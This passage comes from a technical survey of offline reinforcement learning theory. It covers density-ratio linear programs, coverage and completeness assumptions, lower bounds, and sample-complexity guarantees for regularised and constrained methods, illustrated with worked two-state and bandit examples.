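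In the two-state example from the previous section, $\gamma=0.5$ and the only reward is 1 for staying in state 2. If the data are uniform, $\mu=1/4$ for each state-action pair, and the optimal $d=(0,0.5,0.5,0)$ becomes $w=(0,2,2,0)$. The vector $u$ is $(0,0,1/4,0)$, and the objective is still 0.5.

The substitution works only if $d$ puts no mass where $\mu$ has none. Kim and colleagues set $w$ to zero at pairs without data and state the two identities for every $d$, but the identities can fail without this condition. If the data come from the optimal policy, then $\mu=(0,0.5,0.5,0)$. The policy that always stays in state 1 has $d=(1,0,0,0)$, so its $w$ is zero everywhere and $Kw=0$, whereas $Md=(0.5,0)$. The scaled program therefore optimizes only over policies that the data cover. If the data contain no move out of state 1, the program's optimum is 0 instead of 0.5.

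The learner recovers a policy from $w$ by multiplying $w$ by the behaviour policy and normalising, so $\pi(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $w(s,a)\,\mu(a\mid s)$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) and the paper by Ozdaglar and colleagues assume in their main results that the behaviour policy is known, but both also treat the case where the learner has to estimate it.

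With $n$ records, counting gives estimates $u_{\mathcal D}$ and $K_{\mathcal D}$:

$$u_{\mathcal D}^\top w=\frac1n\sum_{i}w(s_i,a_i)\,r_i,\qquad (K_{\mathcal D}w)(s')=\frac1n\sum_i w(s_i,a_i)\big(\mathbf 1\{s_i=s'\}-\gamma\,\mathbf 1\{s_i'=s'\}\big).$$

The empirical program replaces $u$ and $K$ with estimates that are correct on average for any fixed $w$, and it is still linear in $w$. The learner doesn't need to fit a separate transition model.

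### The saddle-point form

The scaled program has one constraint per state, which is too many in a large problem. We can move the constraints into the objective by giving each one a multiplier $v(s)$:

$$L(v,w)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu_0}[v(s)]+\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu,\;s'\sim P}\Big[w(s,a)\big(r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')-v(s)\big)\Big].$$

This function is the Lagrangian, and the learner solves $\max_{w\ge0}\min_v L(v,w)$. If $w$ violates the flow constraint at some state, minimising over $v$ can push $L$ down to minus infinity. When $w$ is feasible, the terms in $v$ cancel, leaving $u^\top w$.

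If we instead maximise over $w$ first, with $v$ fixed, $L$ can be made arbitrarily large whenever $v$ violates a Bellman inequality at a pair in the data. So $v$ is the variable of the primal program, with the Bellman inequalities imposed only at pairs where $\mu$ is positive. As the previous section showed, dropping the other inequalities is harmless if the remaining ones cover every pair that an optimal policy uses.

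The sample version needs the records and $n_0$ draws $s_{0,j}$ from the starting distribution:

$$\hat L(v,w)=\frac{1-\gamma}{n_0}\sum_j v(s_{0,j})+\frac1n\sum_i g_i\,w(s_i,a_i),\qquad g_i=r_i-v(s_i)+\gamma v(s_i').$$

It has $n+n_0$ terms regardless of the number of states, so the learner can choose $v$ and $w$ from function classes $\mathcal V$ and $\mathcal W$ instead of storing a number for every state and state-action pair.

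This form also avoids a bias in the more obvious method of choosing a function $f$ to minimise the average of $(f(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a'))^2$. Chen and Jiang (2019) show in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that, even with unlimited data, this average exceeds the squared error in the Bellman equation by $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value, so the method penalises functions for randomness in the environment. $\hat L$ does not square the next state's value, so one recorded next state is enough for an unbiased estimate.

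### What breaks with finite data

Suppose the two-state log has 100 records. Uniform sampling would give 25 records of each state-action pair on average, but this log happens to have 30 records of moving out of state 1 and 20 of staying in state 2. For the true solution $w=(0,2,2,0)$, the left side of the empirical constraint is $K_{\mathcal D}w=(0.6,-0.1)$ and the right side is $(0.5,0)$, so the true solution is infeasible.

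The problem is worse in large state spaces, because many next states appear in the log only once. If a state has no recorded actions, its equality constraint forces the weight to zero at every recorded state-action pair that led to it. If no next state has a recorded action, all the weights must be zero, which violates the constraints at the starting states.

Kim and colleagues and Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore allow some violation. In a problem with a small number of states, the relaxed constraint is

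$$\|K_{\mathcal D}w-(1-\gamma)\mu_0\|_1\le\epsilon,$$

where the norm is the sum of the absolute violations over all states. The constraint is equivalent to a list of linear inequalities, one for every way of giving each state a sign of plus or minus. For large problems, Ozdaglar and colleagues replace the full list with a class of functions that assign each state a number between −1 and 1.

Another difficulty with the relaxation is that when $w$ violates the flow constraint, the objective can overstate the reward its policy earns. With uniform data, $w=(0,2,2.8,0)$ corresponds to $d=(0,0.5,0.7,0)$, so the objective is 0.7. Normalising $d$ gives the policy that moves once and then stays, which earns 0.5. The flow constraint holds at state 1 and is violated by only 0.1 at state 2.

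Ozdaglar and colleagues bound this discrepancy. For any $d\ge0$, let $\pi$ be the policy obtained by normalising $d$, and let $d^\pi$ be the occupancy measure that $\pi$ really has. Then

$$\big|r^\top d-r^\top d^\pi\big|\;\le\;\frac{\|Md-(1-\gamma)\mu_0\|_1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof compares the state totals $x(s)=\sum_a d(s,a)$ and $x^\pi(s)=\sum_a d^\pi(s,a)$. In each state, $d$ and $d^\pi$ split their totals among the actions in the same way, so they can differ only through $x$ and $x^\pi$. Since $d^\pi$ satisfies the flow constraint exactly, the violation is

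$$Md-(1-\gamma)\mu_0=M(d-d^\pi)=(I-\gamma P_\pi)(x-x^\pi),$$

where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under $\pi$. Multiplying by $P_\pi$ cannot increase the sum of absolute values, so the violation is at least $(1-\gamma)\|x-x^\pi\|_1$. Rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, so the promised and earned rewards differ by at most $\|x-x^\pi\|_1$. Combining the two inequalities proves the lemma.

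In the example, the bound is $0.1/0.5=0.2$, which is exactly the difference between 0.7 and 0.5, so no factor smaller than $1/(1-\gamma)$ works in general. This factor is large when the horizon is long. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation of 0.01 allows an error of 1, as large as the biggest reward.

### Coverage

For a finite sample, it is not enough that $\mu$ is positive wherever a policy goes. If a pair has a density ratio of 50, each record of it counts fifty times over, along with its noise. The concentrability coefficient of a policy is its largest density ratio,

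$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $0/0$ counts as 0.

Single-policy concentrability requires that $C_{\pi^*}$ be at most some constant $C$ for one optimal policy $\pi^*$.

All-policy concentrability is much more demanding. Chen and Jiang call a distribution over state-action pairs admissible if some policy, possibly one that changes over time, produces it at some step $h$. All-policy concentrability requires $\nu(s,a)\le C\mu(s,a)$ for every admissible $\nu$ and every pair. An occupancy measure is a weighted average of admissible distributions, so $C_\pi\le C$ for every policy.

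For the two-state example with uniform data, the coefficients are as follows.

| Policy | Occupancy measure | $C_\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| move once, then stay (optimal) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 |
| always stay | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| always move | (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3) | 8/3 |

The all-policy constant is 4, because for each pair, some policy is certain to visit it at some step. If the data come from the optimal policy instead, the optimal policy's coefficient falls to 1 and the all-policy constant becomes infinite.

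Data can thus be ideal for finding a good policy and still fail the all-policy condition. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy usually takes the better action. If it takes the worse action once in a thousand times, the optimal policy has a coefficient of about 1.001, but the all-policy constant is 1,000 because it also covers the policy that always takes the worse action.

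All-policy concentrability also restricts the environment. Chen and Jiang describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different leaf, and one leaf has a slightly higher average reward than the others. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has about a million leaves, so any data distribution gives some leaf a probability of at most one in a million, and $C$ is at least a million. They prove that no algorithm can reliably find the best leaf with a number of samples polynomial in the depth, even with the most favourable data distribution.

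A large state space does not always have this problem. Chen and Jiang show that if the states are camera images generated at random from a small number of hidden situations, some data distribution has a constant equal to the number of hidden situations times the number of actions, regardless of how many images are possible.

### Realizability and completeness

The other kind of assumption concerns the function class the learner searches. A class is realizable if it contains the target function. This means $Q^*\in\mathcal F$ for action values, $v^*\in\mathcal V$ for state values, or $w^*\in\mathcal W$ for the density ratio of an optimal policy.

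Completeness involves an operator, usually the Bellman operator

$$(\mathcal Tf)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}f(s',a').$$

A pair of classes $(\mathcal F,\mathcal G)$ is complete under $\mathcal T$ if $\mathcal Tf\in\mathcal G$ for every $f\in\mathcal F$. If this holds with $\mathcal G=\mathcal F$, then $\mathcal F$ is called Bellman-complete.

Fitted Q-iteration needs this property because each round fits a function to $\mathcal Tf$, where $f$ is the previous round's estimate. Kang's example of diverging regression lacks it because the Bellman operator maps $(\theta,2\theta)$ to $(1.98\theta,1.98\theta)$, which is outside the class unless $\theta=0$.

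Adding functions to a class cannot hurt realizability, because it never removes the function that the learner is looking for, but it can break completeness. In the two-state example, the class containing only $v^*=(1,2)$ is Bellman-complete, because the Bellman operator for state values leaves $v^*$ unchanged. If we add the function $(0,0)$, the class is no longer complete, because the operator maps $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, which is not in the class. Adding $(0,1)$ as well does not help, because the operator maps it to $(0.5,1.5)$, then $(0.75,1.75)$, then $(0.875,1.875)$, and so on. The sequence approaches $(1,2)$ but never reaches it, so restoring completeness takes infinitely many new functions. A practitioner who switches to a bigger neural network may lose completeness in the same way.

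Chen and Jiang give another example of how strong Bellman completeness is. Suppose the class treats certain groups of states as identical and allows any value for each group. It is realizable if the states in each group have the same optimal action values. It is Bellman-complete exactly when the states in each group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group.

With all-policy concentrability and Bellman completeness, the number of samples fitted Q-iteration needs grows with $C$ and $\ln|\mathcal F|$ but not with the number of states. Chen and Jiang conjectured that no similar result is possible if realizability replaces completeness. They could not prove the conjecture, and showed that two standard ways of constructing a counterexample to such a result would fail.

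### Good coverage and a realizable value class are not enough

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, using a problem in which only the first action matters. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random "planted" state. The planted states are a hidden subset of a large set of intermediate states, and no policy can reach the rest of that set.

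From a planted state the process moves to X, where the reward is 1 at every step, or to Y, where it is 0. From an unplanted state it moves to Z or to Y. The learner has to work out which of two families the problem belongs to:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| probability of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| probability of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
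| reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| better first action | 1 | 2 |

The data include all the intermediate states equally often. In both families, 1/8 of the records from these states lead to X, 3/8 lead to Z and 1/2 lead to Y, so the overall frequencies do not distinguish the families. The reward at Z would distinguish them, but the data contain no records from Z. All-policy concentrability still holds because no policy can reach Z, and its constant is at most 16.

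The learner could tell the families apart if it knew which states were planted. Records of action 2 identify some of them, but the learner needs another record from the same state to find out what happens next. Such repeats are rare when there are many more states than records.

Planted and unplanted states also have the same value within each family, because $1/4\times1=3/4\times1/3$ in the first and $1/2\times1=1/2\times1$ in the second. A class of two functions therefore contains the action values of every policy in every problem of both families. Even so, Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm with fewer than about $|S|^{1/3}$ samples loses a constant fraction of the maximum return on some problem in the families. An online learner would only need to try each first action a few times.

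The first construction is open to the objection that a log would not normally contain states that no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues' second construction avoids this by drawing the data from a mixture of policies. It stacks several layers of planted and unplanted states, so Z is reachable, but only with exponentially small probability. The number of samples must then be either polynomial in the number of states, up to logarithmic factors, or exponential in the coverage constant or in $1/(1-\gamma)$.

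In both constructions the learner sees isolated transitions, and Foster and colleagues left open whether whole trajectories would help. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that they do when all-policy concentrability holds with coefficient $C$ and the action values of every policy are linear in $k$ known features. With $H$ steps per trajectory, on the order of $C^3H^7k^3/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal.

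Completeness would also rule out the first construction, but the function class would have to be enormous. Applying the Bellman operator of a problem in family 2 to the value function of family 1 gives values three times as large on planted states as on unplanted ones. A complete class therefore needs a different function for every hidden subset. With 100 intermediate states, there are about $2.4\times10^{23}$ subsets of size 25.

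### What a class of density ratios adds

The scaled program suggests a different assumption, which is that the learner also has a realizable class $\mathcal W$ of density ratios. Such a class makes it possible to test a candidate value function where it matters. For any $f$, the weighted average

$$\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[w(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-r(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big)\Big]$$

equals the average Bellman error of $f$ over the pairs that a policy visits, if $w$ is that policy's density ratio. The learner can estimate this average for every $w$ in $\mathcal W$ and discard any $f$ for which one of the averages is far from zero. If $\mathcal W$ contains $w^*$, the remaining functions all have a small average error along the optimal policy's path. No step fits a function to $\mathcal Tf$, so this test does not need completeness.

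As Zhan and colleagues point out, this does not contradict the lower bound. In family 2 of Foster and colleagues' first construction, the optimal policy's density ratio is positive on the planted states and zero on the unplanted ones. A realizable $\mathcal W$ must contain a function for every possible subset of planted states, so $\ln|\mathcal W|$ grows in proportion to the number of states. A guarantee that depends on $\ln|\mathcal W|$ then requires at least as many samples as the lower bound. The assumption helps only when someone knows enough about the problem to write down a small class that contains $w^*$.

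Such knowledge is harder to obtain for density ratios than for values, because $w^*$ depends on how the data were collected as well as on the decision process, while $Q^*$ depends only on the process. In the two-state example, uniform data give $w^*=(0,2,2,0)$. If the shares of the four pairs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 instead, the same policy has $w^*=(0,2.5,0.83,0)$. A class that is realizable for one hospital's records may therefore not be realizable for another's, even if the patients and the best treatment are the same. The class must also allow weights at least as large as $C_{\pi^*}$, and larger weights make estimates noisier.

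The saddle-point method can fail even when the value and density-ratio classes are both realizable and single-policy concentrability holds. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, the first action leads from state A to either B or C. State B has a reward of 1. In C, one of two actions has a reward of 1, but the data contain no records from C, so the learner cannot tell which. The optimal value is 1 in all three states, and $\mathcal V$ contains only the optimal value function.

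One member of $\mathcal W$ describes the safe policy, which goes to B. Another puts its weight on the action that leads to C and then on B. This badly violates the flow constraint, because the process arrives at C while the weight is on B. However, $v$ is the same at B and C, so the shortage at C cancels the excess at B, and $L$ has the same value for both members of $\mathcal W$. Even with unlimited data, the learner may choose the second and have to guess which action to take in C. The constraint-violation lemma does not help, because with a small class $\mathcal V$ the learner can check the flow constraint only in a few combinations of states.

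Completeness does not remove this kind of trap, as Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, proved. In their construction, two first actions differ in value by only $\Delta$. The better one leads to a state where the data contain the best action, while the other leads to a state where the best action is missing and a wrong guess is costly. The value class has four functions and is Bellman-complete, and the data cover the optimal policy with a constant of at most 2. To get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, the learner still needs at least on the order of

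$$\frac1\epsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt{|S|},\,\frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

samples. Whole trajectories don't remove the obstacle either, though the bound then also depends on the number of steps. The learner may know the optimal values almost exactly and still not know which action is safe to take. Liu and colleagues conclude that some further condition is unavoidable, such as a minimum gap between the best and second-best actions, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

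## Guarantees for offline policy learning with general function classes

The saddle-point method can fail even when its function classes contain the correct solutions. Each theorem below therefore relies on an addition, such as an extra term in the objective, a constraint, or an assumption about the decision process. In this section, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $B$ is the largest weight that any member of $\mathcal W$ assigns. The loss of a policy $\hat\pi$ is its shortfall in reward per step, $r^\top d^{\pi^*}-r^\top d^{\hat\pi}$, which is $1-\gamma$ times its shortfall in return. The benchmark is a loss that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate for estimating an average from $n$ records.

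### How the plain method fails

The failure occurs even with one state and one step. *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that for every sample size there is a two-armed bandit in which the plain method loses 1/6 with constant probability, even though both classes are realizable and the data cover the better arm.

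Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, and the data contain both arms equally often. The optimal density ratio is $w^*=(2,0)$. Let $\mathcal W$ contain $w^*$ and one other candidate, $(0,\,0.02)$, and let $\mathcal V$ contain only the correct value, 0.8. The objective $L(v,w)$ is 0.8 at $w^*$ and 0.795 at the other candidate. With 1,000 records, the estimate of $L$ at $w^*$ has a standard error of about 0.018, so the learner picks the wrong candidate about 39% of the time. Normalising $(0,\,0.02)$ gives the policy that always pulls the worse arm, whose expected reward is 0.5 below the optimum.

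The total mass $m=\sum_a w(a)\mu(a)$ should be 1, but for the bad candidate it is 0.01. Normalising divides by this number, so the loss of the resulting policy is

$$v^*-\sum_a\pi_w(a)\,r(a)\;=\;\frac{L(v^*,w^*)-L(v^*,w)}{m},$$

which is $0.005/0.01=0.5$ here. More data shrink the numerator like $n^{-1/2}$, but nothing in the plain method keeps $m$ away from zero.

### A strongly convex regulariser

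Zhan and colleagues subtract a penalty on the density ratio and solve

$$\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\min_{v\in\mathcal V}\;\hat L(v,w)-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i f\big(w(s_i,a_i)\big),$$

where $f$ is strongly convex, for example $f(w)=w^2/2$. They call the algorithm PRO-RL. Let $L_\alpha$ be the regularised objective with exact averages, $\hat L_\alpha$ its estimate from the data, and $(v_\alpha,w_\alpha)$ the solution of the exact problem without any restriction to function classes. The theorem assumes that $v_\alpha\in\mathcal V$, that $w_\alpha\in\mathcal W$, and that the data cover the policy of $w_\alpha$.

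In the bandit with $\alpha=0.05$, $w_\alpha$ is still $(2,0)$, but $v_\alpha$ falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The objective adds $v$ for each unit of missing mass, so missing mass now contributes less than mass on the best arm, whereas at $v=0.8$ it contributed the same amount. The two candidates score 0.75 and 0.696, and the learner confuses them only about 0.1% of the time.

The proof for general decision processes works differently. Suppose that $\hat L_\alpha$ is within $e$ of $L_\alpha$ for every $v$ and $w$ in the classes, where $e$ shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ and grows with $\ln|\mathcal V||\mathcal W|$. If $\hat w$ is the learner's solution, then

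$$L_\alpha(v_\alpha,\hat w)\ge\hat L_\alpha(v_\alpha,\hat w)-e\ge\min_{v\in\mathcal V}\hat L_\alpha(v,\hat w)-e\ge\min_{v\in\mathcal V}\hat L_\alpha(v,w_\alpha)-e\ge L_\alpha(v_\alpha,w_\alpha)-2e.$$

The second inequality holds because $v_\alpha$ is in $\mathcal V$, and the third because $w_\alpha$ is in $\mathcal W$ and $\hat w$ is the best member of $\mathcal W$ on the data. The last inequality holds because $v_\alpha$ minimises $L_\alpha(\cdot,w_\alpha)$. No step applies an operator to a whole class, so the proof does not need completeness.

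So $\hat w$ nearly maximises $L_\alpha(v_\alpha,\cdot)$. Without the regulariser this function is linear in $w$, and two very different weights can have nearly the same objective. With $f(w)=w^2/2$, the objective falls by at least $\alpha/2$ times the mean squared distance from $w_\alpha$, so the root-mean-square distance between $\hat w$ and $w_\alpha$ is at most $2\sqrt{e/\alpha}$. Similar weights give similar policies, and the total loss is at most

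$$\alpha B_f+\frac{4}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{e}{\alpha}},$$

where $B_f$ is the largest value of $f$ on the range of the weights. The term $\alpha B_f$ is the bias from solving the regularised problem instead of the original one.

The square root turns an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ into one of order $n^{-1/4}$. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the bias but makes the weights less stable. The best compromise is $\alpha\propto n^{-1/6}$, which gives a loss of order $n^{-1/6}$. Reducing the loss by a factor of ten therefore requires a million times as much data, compared with a hundred times as much at the benchmark rate.

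The bias can vanish before $\alpha$ reaches zero. In the bandit, the regularised optimum pulls the better arm 75% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$ and all the time once $\alpha\le0.25$. Zhan and colleagues prove that every finite decision process has a threshold below which $w_\alpha$ is an optimal density ratio of the original problem. A learner who knew the threshold could fix $\alpha$ there and achieve a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, but the threshold depends on the unknown decision process.

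The coverage assumption is a bigger concern than the rate. To compete with $\pi^*$, this version of the theorem requires data that cover both $\pi^*$ and the regularised optimum, which spreads its actions more widely. In the previous section's example, state A leads either to B, which the data cover, or to C, which they don't. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse it with data in which a quarter of the records are moves from A to B, half are moves from A to C, and a quarter come from B. The mean squared weight is 2 for the safe policy and 1.5 for the one that goes to C, so a quadratic regulariser favours the wrong policy. This does not contradict the theorem, because the regularised optimum sometimes visits C, which the data do not cover, and so the coverage assumption fails.

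Zhan and colleagues remove the extra coverage condition by adding the constraint $w\le B$ to the program, so the data cover the regularised optimum by construction. If no optimal policy is covered, the learner competes with the best policy whose density ratio is at most $B$. The classes must then contain the solution of this capped problem, and $\mu$ must be the occupancy measure of the behaviour policy. The A, B, C example violates the last condition, since a real log with moves into C would also contain records from C.

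They also allow for function classes that only approximately contain the solution and for an optimiser that stops early. An error of size $\epsilon_0$ from these sources leaves a loss of order $\epsilon_0^{1/3}$ that more data cannot remove. For example, an error of 0.001 leaves a loss of 0.1, up to constants.

Without the regulariser, the proven rate is $n^{-1/2}$, but it requires much stronger coverage. The data must cover the states that any policy visits, and the optimal policy must visit each state at least a fixed fraction as often as it appears in the data. The second requirement lets the learner discard any $w$ whose mass in some state is too small.

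### A penalty on invalid occupancies

Rashidinejad and colleagues concluded that the regulariser helps by keeping the mass $m$ near its correct value, so they penalise the error in the mass directly. In a bandit, they subtract $(m-1)^2$ from the objective. This penalty is zero at the true solution, so it introduces no bias, and it is 0.98 for the bad candidate. Adding a squared constraint violation to a Lagrangian is a standard optimisation technique called the augmented Lagrangian method.

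For a decision process, the penalty compares the state frequencies that $w$ implies with those of the policy that comes from normalising it:

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi_w}}\left[\left(\frac{\sum_a w(s,a)\mu(s,a)}{d^{\pi_w}(s)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Because the weights are bounded, the implied frequencies are at most $B$ times those in the data. The penalty keeps the true frequencies from being much larger than the implied ones in most states, so the learned policy mostly goes where there are data. In the A, B, C example, the penalty rules out the unsafe candidate, which implies that C is never visited even though its policy goes there.

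In bandits the same method gives a loss of order $n^{-1/2}$, because the numerator in the formula above is of that order and $m$ stays above a constant. A regulariser with $\alpha\propto n^{-1/2}$ also achieves this rate, so Zhan and colleagues' analysis is not tight there. This result does not carry over to contextual bandits, which have many states but only one step. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every choice of $\alpha$, the regularised method converges more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$ on some contextual bandit. An $\alpha$ small enough to avoid bias is too small to ensure that the mass is correct in nearly every state.

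With several steps the penalty is hard to estimate, because $d^{\pi_w}$ is the occupancy of a policy that nobody has run. Rashidinejad and colleagues rewrite it as a minimum over an auxiliary function $u$, which solves a Bellman equation for $\pi_w$ with an artificial reward. The class of auxiliary functions must contain the right $u$ for every $w$ in $\mathcal W$, which is a completeness-type assumption. The learner also needs either a class of transition models that contains the true one, or another class of auxiliary functions with a similar property. Under these assumptions, realizability of $v^*$ and $w^*$, and ordinary single-policy concentrability, the loss is of order

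$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^4\sqrt n},$$

counting the range of the value functions, which contributes one of the four factors.

Rashidinejad and colleagues call the method practical but leave experiments to future work. The objective is generally not concave in $w$, even if all the classes are convex, because it contains the policy $\pi_w$, which is a ratio of weights.

### A bound on the flow violation

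Ozdaglar and colleagues get the same rate in $n$ with a simpler program. They maximise the estimated reward $u_{\mathcal D}^\top w$ over $\mathcal W$ and require

$$x^\top\big(K_{\mathcal D}w-(1-\gamma)\mu_0\big)\le E_n\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal X,\qquad E_n=B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\mathcal X||\mathcal W|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This is the relaxed constraint from the previous section, where the functions in $\mathcal X$ assign each state a number between −1 and 1. If $x$ is the sign of the flow violation in each state, the left side with exact averages equals the sum of the absolute violations. The method assumes that single-policy concentrability holds, that $w^*\in\mathcal W$, and that $\mathcal X$ contains the corresponding sign function for every $w\in\mathcal W$. It doesn't use a value function, so $v^*$ need not be realizable.

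The proof has three steps. The true $w^*$ has no flow violation, so with high probability its estimated violation is below $E_n$ and it remains feasible. The learner's solution $w_{\mathcal D}$ therefore has at least as much estimated reward as $w^*$. Finally, because $\mathcal X$ contains the sign function of $w_{\mathcal D}$, the true violation of $w_{\mathcal D}$ is at most about $2E_n$, and the constraint-violation lemma bounds the gap between the reward it promises and the reward its policy earns. Every error enters linearly, with no square root and no bias to balance. With probability at least $1-6\delta$, the loss is at most

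$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,B}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal X||\mathcal W|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

In any given decision process, the members of $\mathcal W$ have at most $|\mathcal W|$ distinct sign functions, so there is a small $\mathcal X$ that satisfies completeness. But the signs depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Without any knowledge of them, the learner would have to include every pattern of signs in $\mathcal X$, and then $\ln|\mathcal X|$ is at least $|S|\ln 2$.

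That is acceptable in the tabular case, where the state space is small and the learner can store a number for every state and action. Taking $\mathcal X=[-1,1]^{|S|}$ and limiting the total weight in each state to $B$, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove a loss of at most

$$\frac{2B}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\ln(2|A|+2)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Their bound scales as $(1-\gamma)^{-1}$, compared with $(1-\gamma)^{-3/2}$ in the best earlier tabular result they cite. The known lower bound is of order $\sqrt{|S|/((1-\gamma)n)}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, their bound is 10 times larger than this, ignoring logarithms and the coverage constant. They expect a finer concentration inequality to close the gap.

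These constants are far too large to use for deciding how much data to collect. In the two-state example with uniform data, $|S|=|A|=2$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $B=2$, and the tabular bound requires about 106,000 records to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 94% probability. Because the transitions in that example are deterministic, four records, one for each state-action pair, would fully determine the problem.

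### A gap between the best and second-best actions

The other theorem of Ozdaglar and colleagues needs only realizability of $v^*$ and $w^*$, but assumes that every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least $\Delta$. In the two-state example, the slack table gives $\Delta=0.5$.

They change the starting distribution in the linear program from $\mu_0$ to the state distribution of the data, also written $\mu$. A policy that starts there visits each state at least $1-\gamma$ times as often as the data do, simply because of the first step. So the learner can discard every $w$ that violates

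$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,\mu(a\mid s)\ge 1-\gamma\quad\text{for every state } s$$

without losing $w^*$. This keeps the denominator away from zero when the learner normalises. In the bandit, where $\gamma=0$, it removes the bad candidate at once.

The gap enters through the formula for the duality gap. At $v^*$ the slack of a pair equals $v^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, which is zero for optimal actions and at least $\Delta$ for the rest. The learner's solution has a duality gap of order $n^{-1/2}$ at $v^*$, so

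$$\Delta\sum_{(s,a)\ \text{suboptimal}}w(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}w(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\,\big[v^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{B}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt n}.$$

The total weight on suboptimal actions is therefore small, and normalising multiplies it by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The final loss, for a process that starts from the data distribution, is of order

$$\frac{B\,C_{\max}}{\Delta\,(1-\gamma)^3\sqrt n}.$$

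The constant $C_{\max}$ bounds the state density ratio of every optimal policy whose actions appear in the data. To start from $\mu_0$ instead, one multiplies by the largest ratio of $\mu_0$ to $\mu$. The algorithm does not use the gap $\Delta$, but the guarantee depends on it. With a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many records.

Coverage must also be somewhat stronger than usual. If the data contain several optimal actions in a state, the data must cover the policy that mixes all of them. The A, B, C example fails this condition because the data include the optimal action of moving to C but don't show what to do there. Ozdaglar and colleagues show that if $\mu$ is the long-run distribution of the behaviour policy, the condition follows from ordinary coverage with the process starting from $\mu$.

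Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, had used a gap differently. For processes with $H$ steps, their algorithm searches a class $\mathcal F$ of action-value functions. It discards every function whose own gap, between its best and second-best actions, is below a threshold, and applies the average-Bellman-error test from the previous section to the rest. Among the functions that pass, it selects the function $\hat f$ with the lowest value at the starting state and returns its greedy policy.

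Since $Q^*$ passes the tests, the value that $\hat f$ assigns to the starting state is at most the optimal return $J^*$, apart from sampling error. Following $\pi^*$ step by step also shows that

$$\max_a\hat f(s_0,a)=J^*+(\text{total Bellman error along }\pi^*)+\mathbb E^{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_h\big(\max_a\hat f(s_h,a)-\hat f(s_h,a_h)\big)\Big].$$

The total Bellman error is at least $-e$, where $e$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the last term is at most about $e$. Each time the greedy policy of $\hat f$ disagrees with $\pi^*$, that term grows by at least the gap of $\hat f$. The expected number of disagreements is therefore at most $e/\Delta$, and each reduces the expected return by at most $H$.

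This argument uses the gap of $\hat f$, not that of $Q^*$, so the algorithm needs the initial screening. The user must know a lower bound on the gap of $Q^*$ or find one with some online interaction, and the optimal action must be unique in every state. Without any gap assumption, Chen and Jiang can still estimate the optimal return, because that part of the argument doesn't use the gap. The estimate helps in judging a candidate policy whose return is known.

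### The guarantees side by side

The table gives the dependence on $n$ and the horizon and omits logarithms and coverage constants. In the rows with $H$, the loss is in total reward over $H$ steps and should be divided by $H$ before comparison with the other rows. The next subsection explains the 2026 result in the last row, and the factor $H^3$ in the row above it also comes from that analysis.

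| Method | Data must cover | Function classes | Loss | Horizon factor | Tractable with convex classes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, regularised | $\pi^*$ and the regularised optimum, or $\pi^*$ alone with capped weights | $v_\alpha$ and $w_\alpha$ realizable | $n^{-1/6}$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-1}$ | yes |
| Zhan and colleagues, unregularised | states of all policies, plus a lower bound on the optimal ratio | $v^*$ and $w^*$ realizable | $n^{-1/2}$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-1}$ | yes |
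| Rashidinejad and colleagues | $\pi^*$ | $v^*$ and $w^*$ realizable, auxiliary classes complete or model realizable | $n^{-1/2}$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ | not in general |
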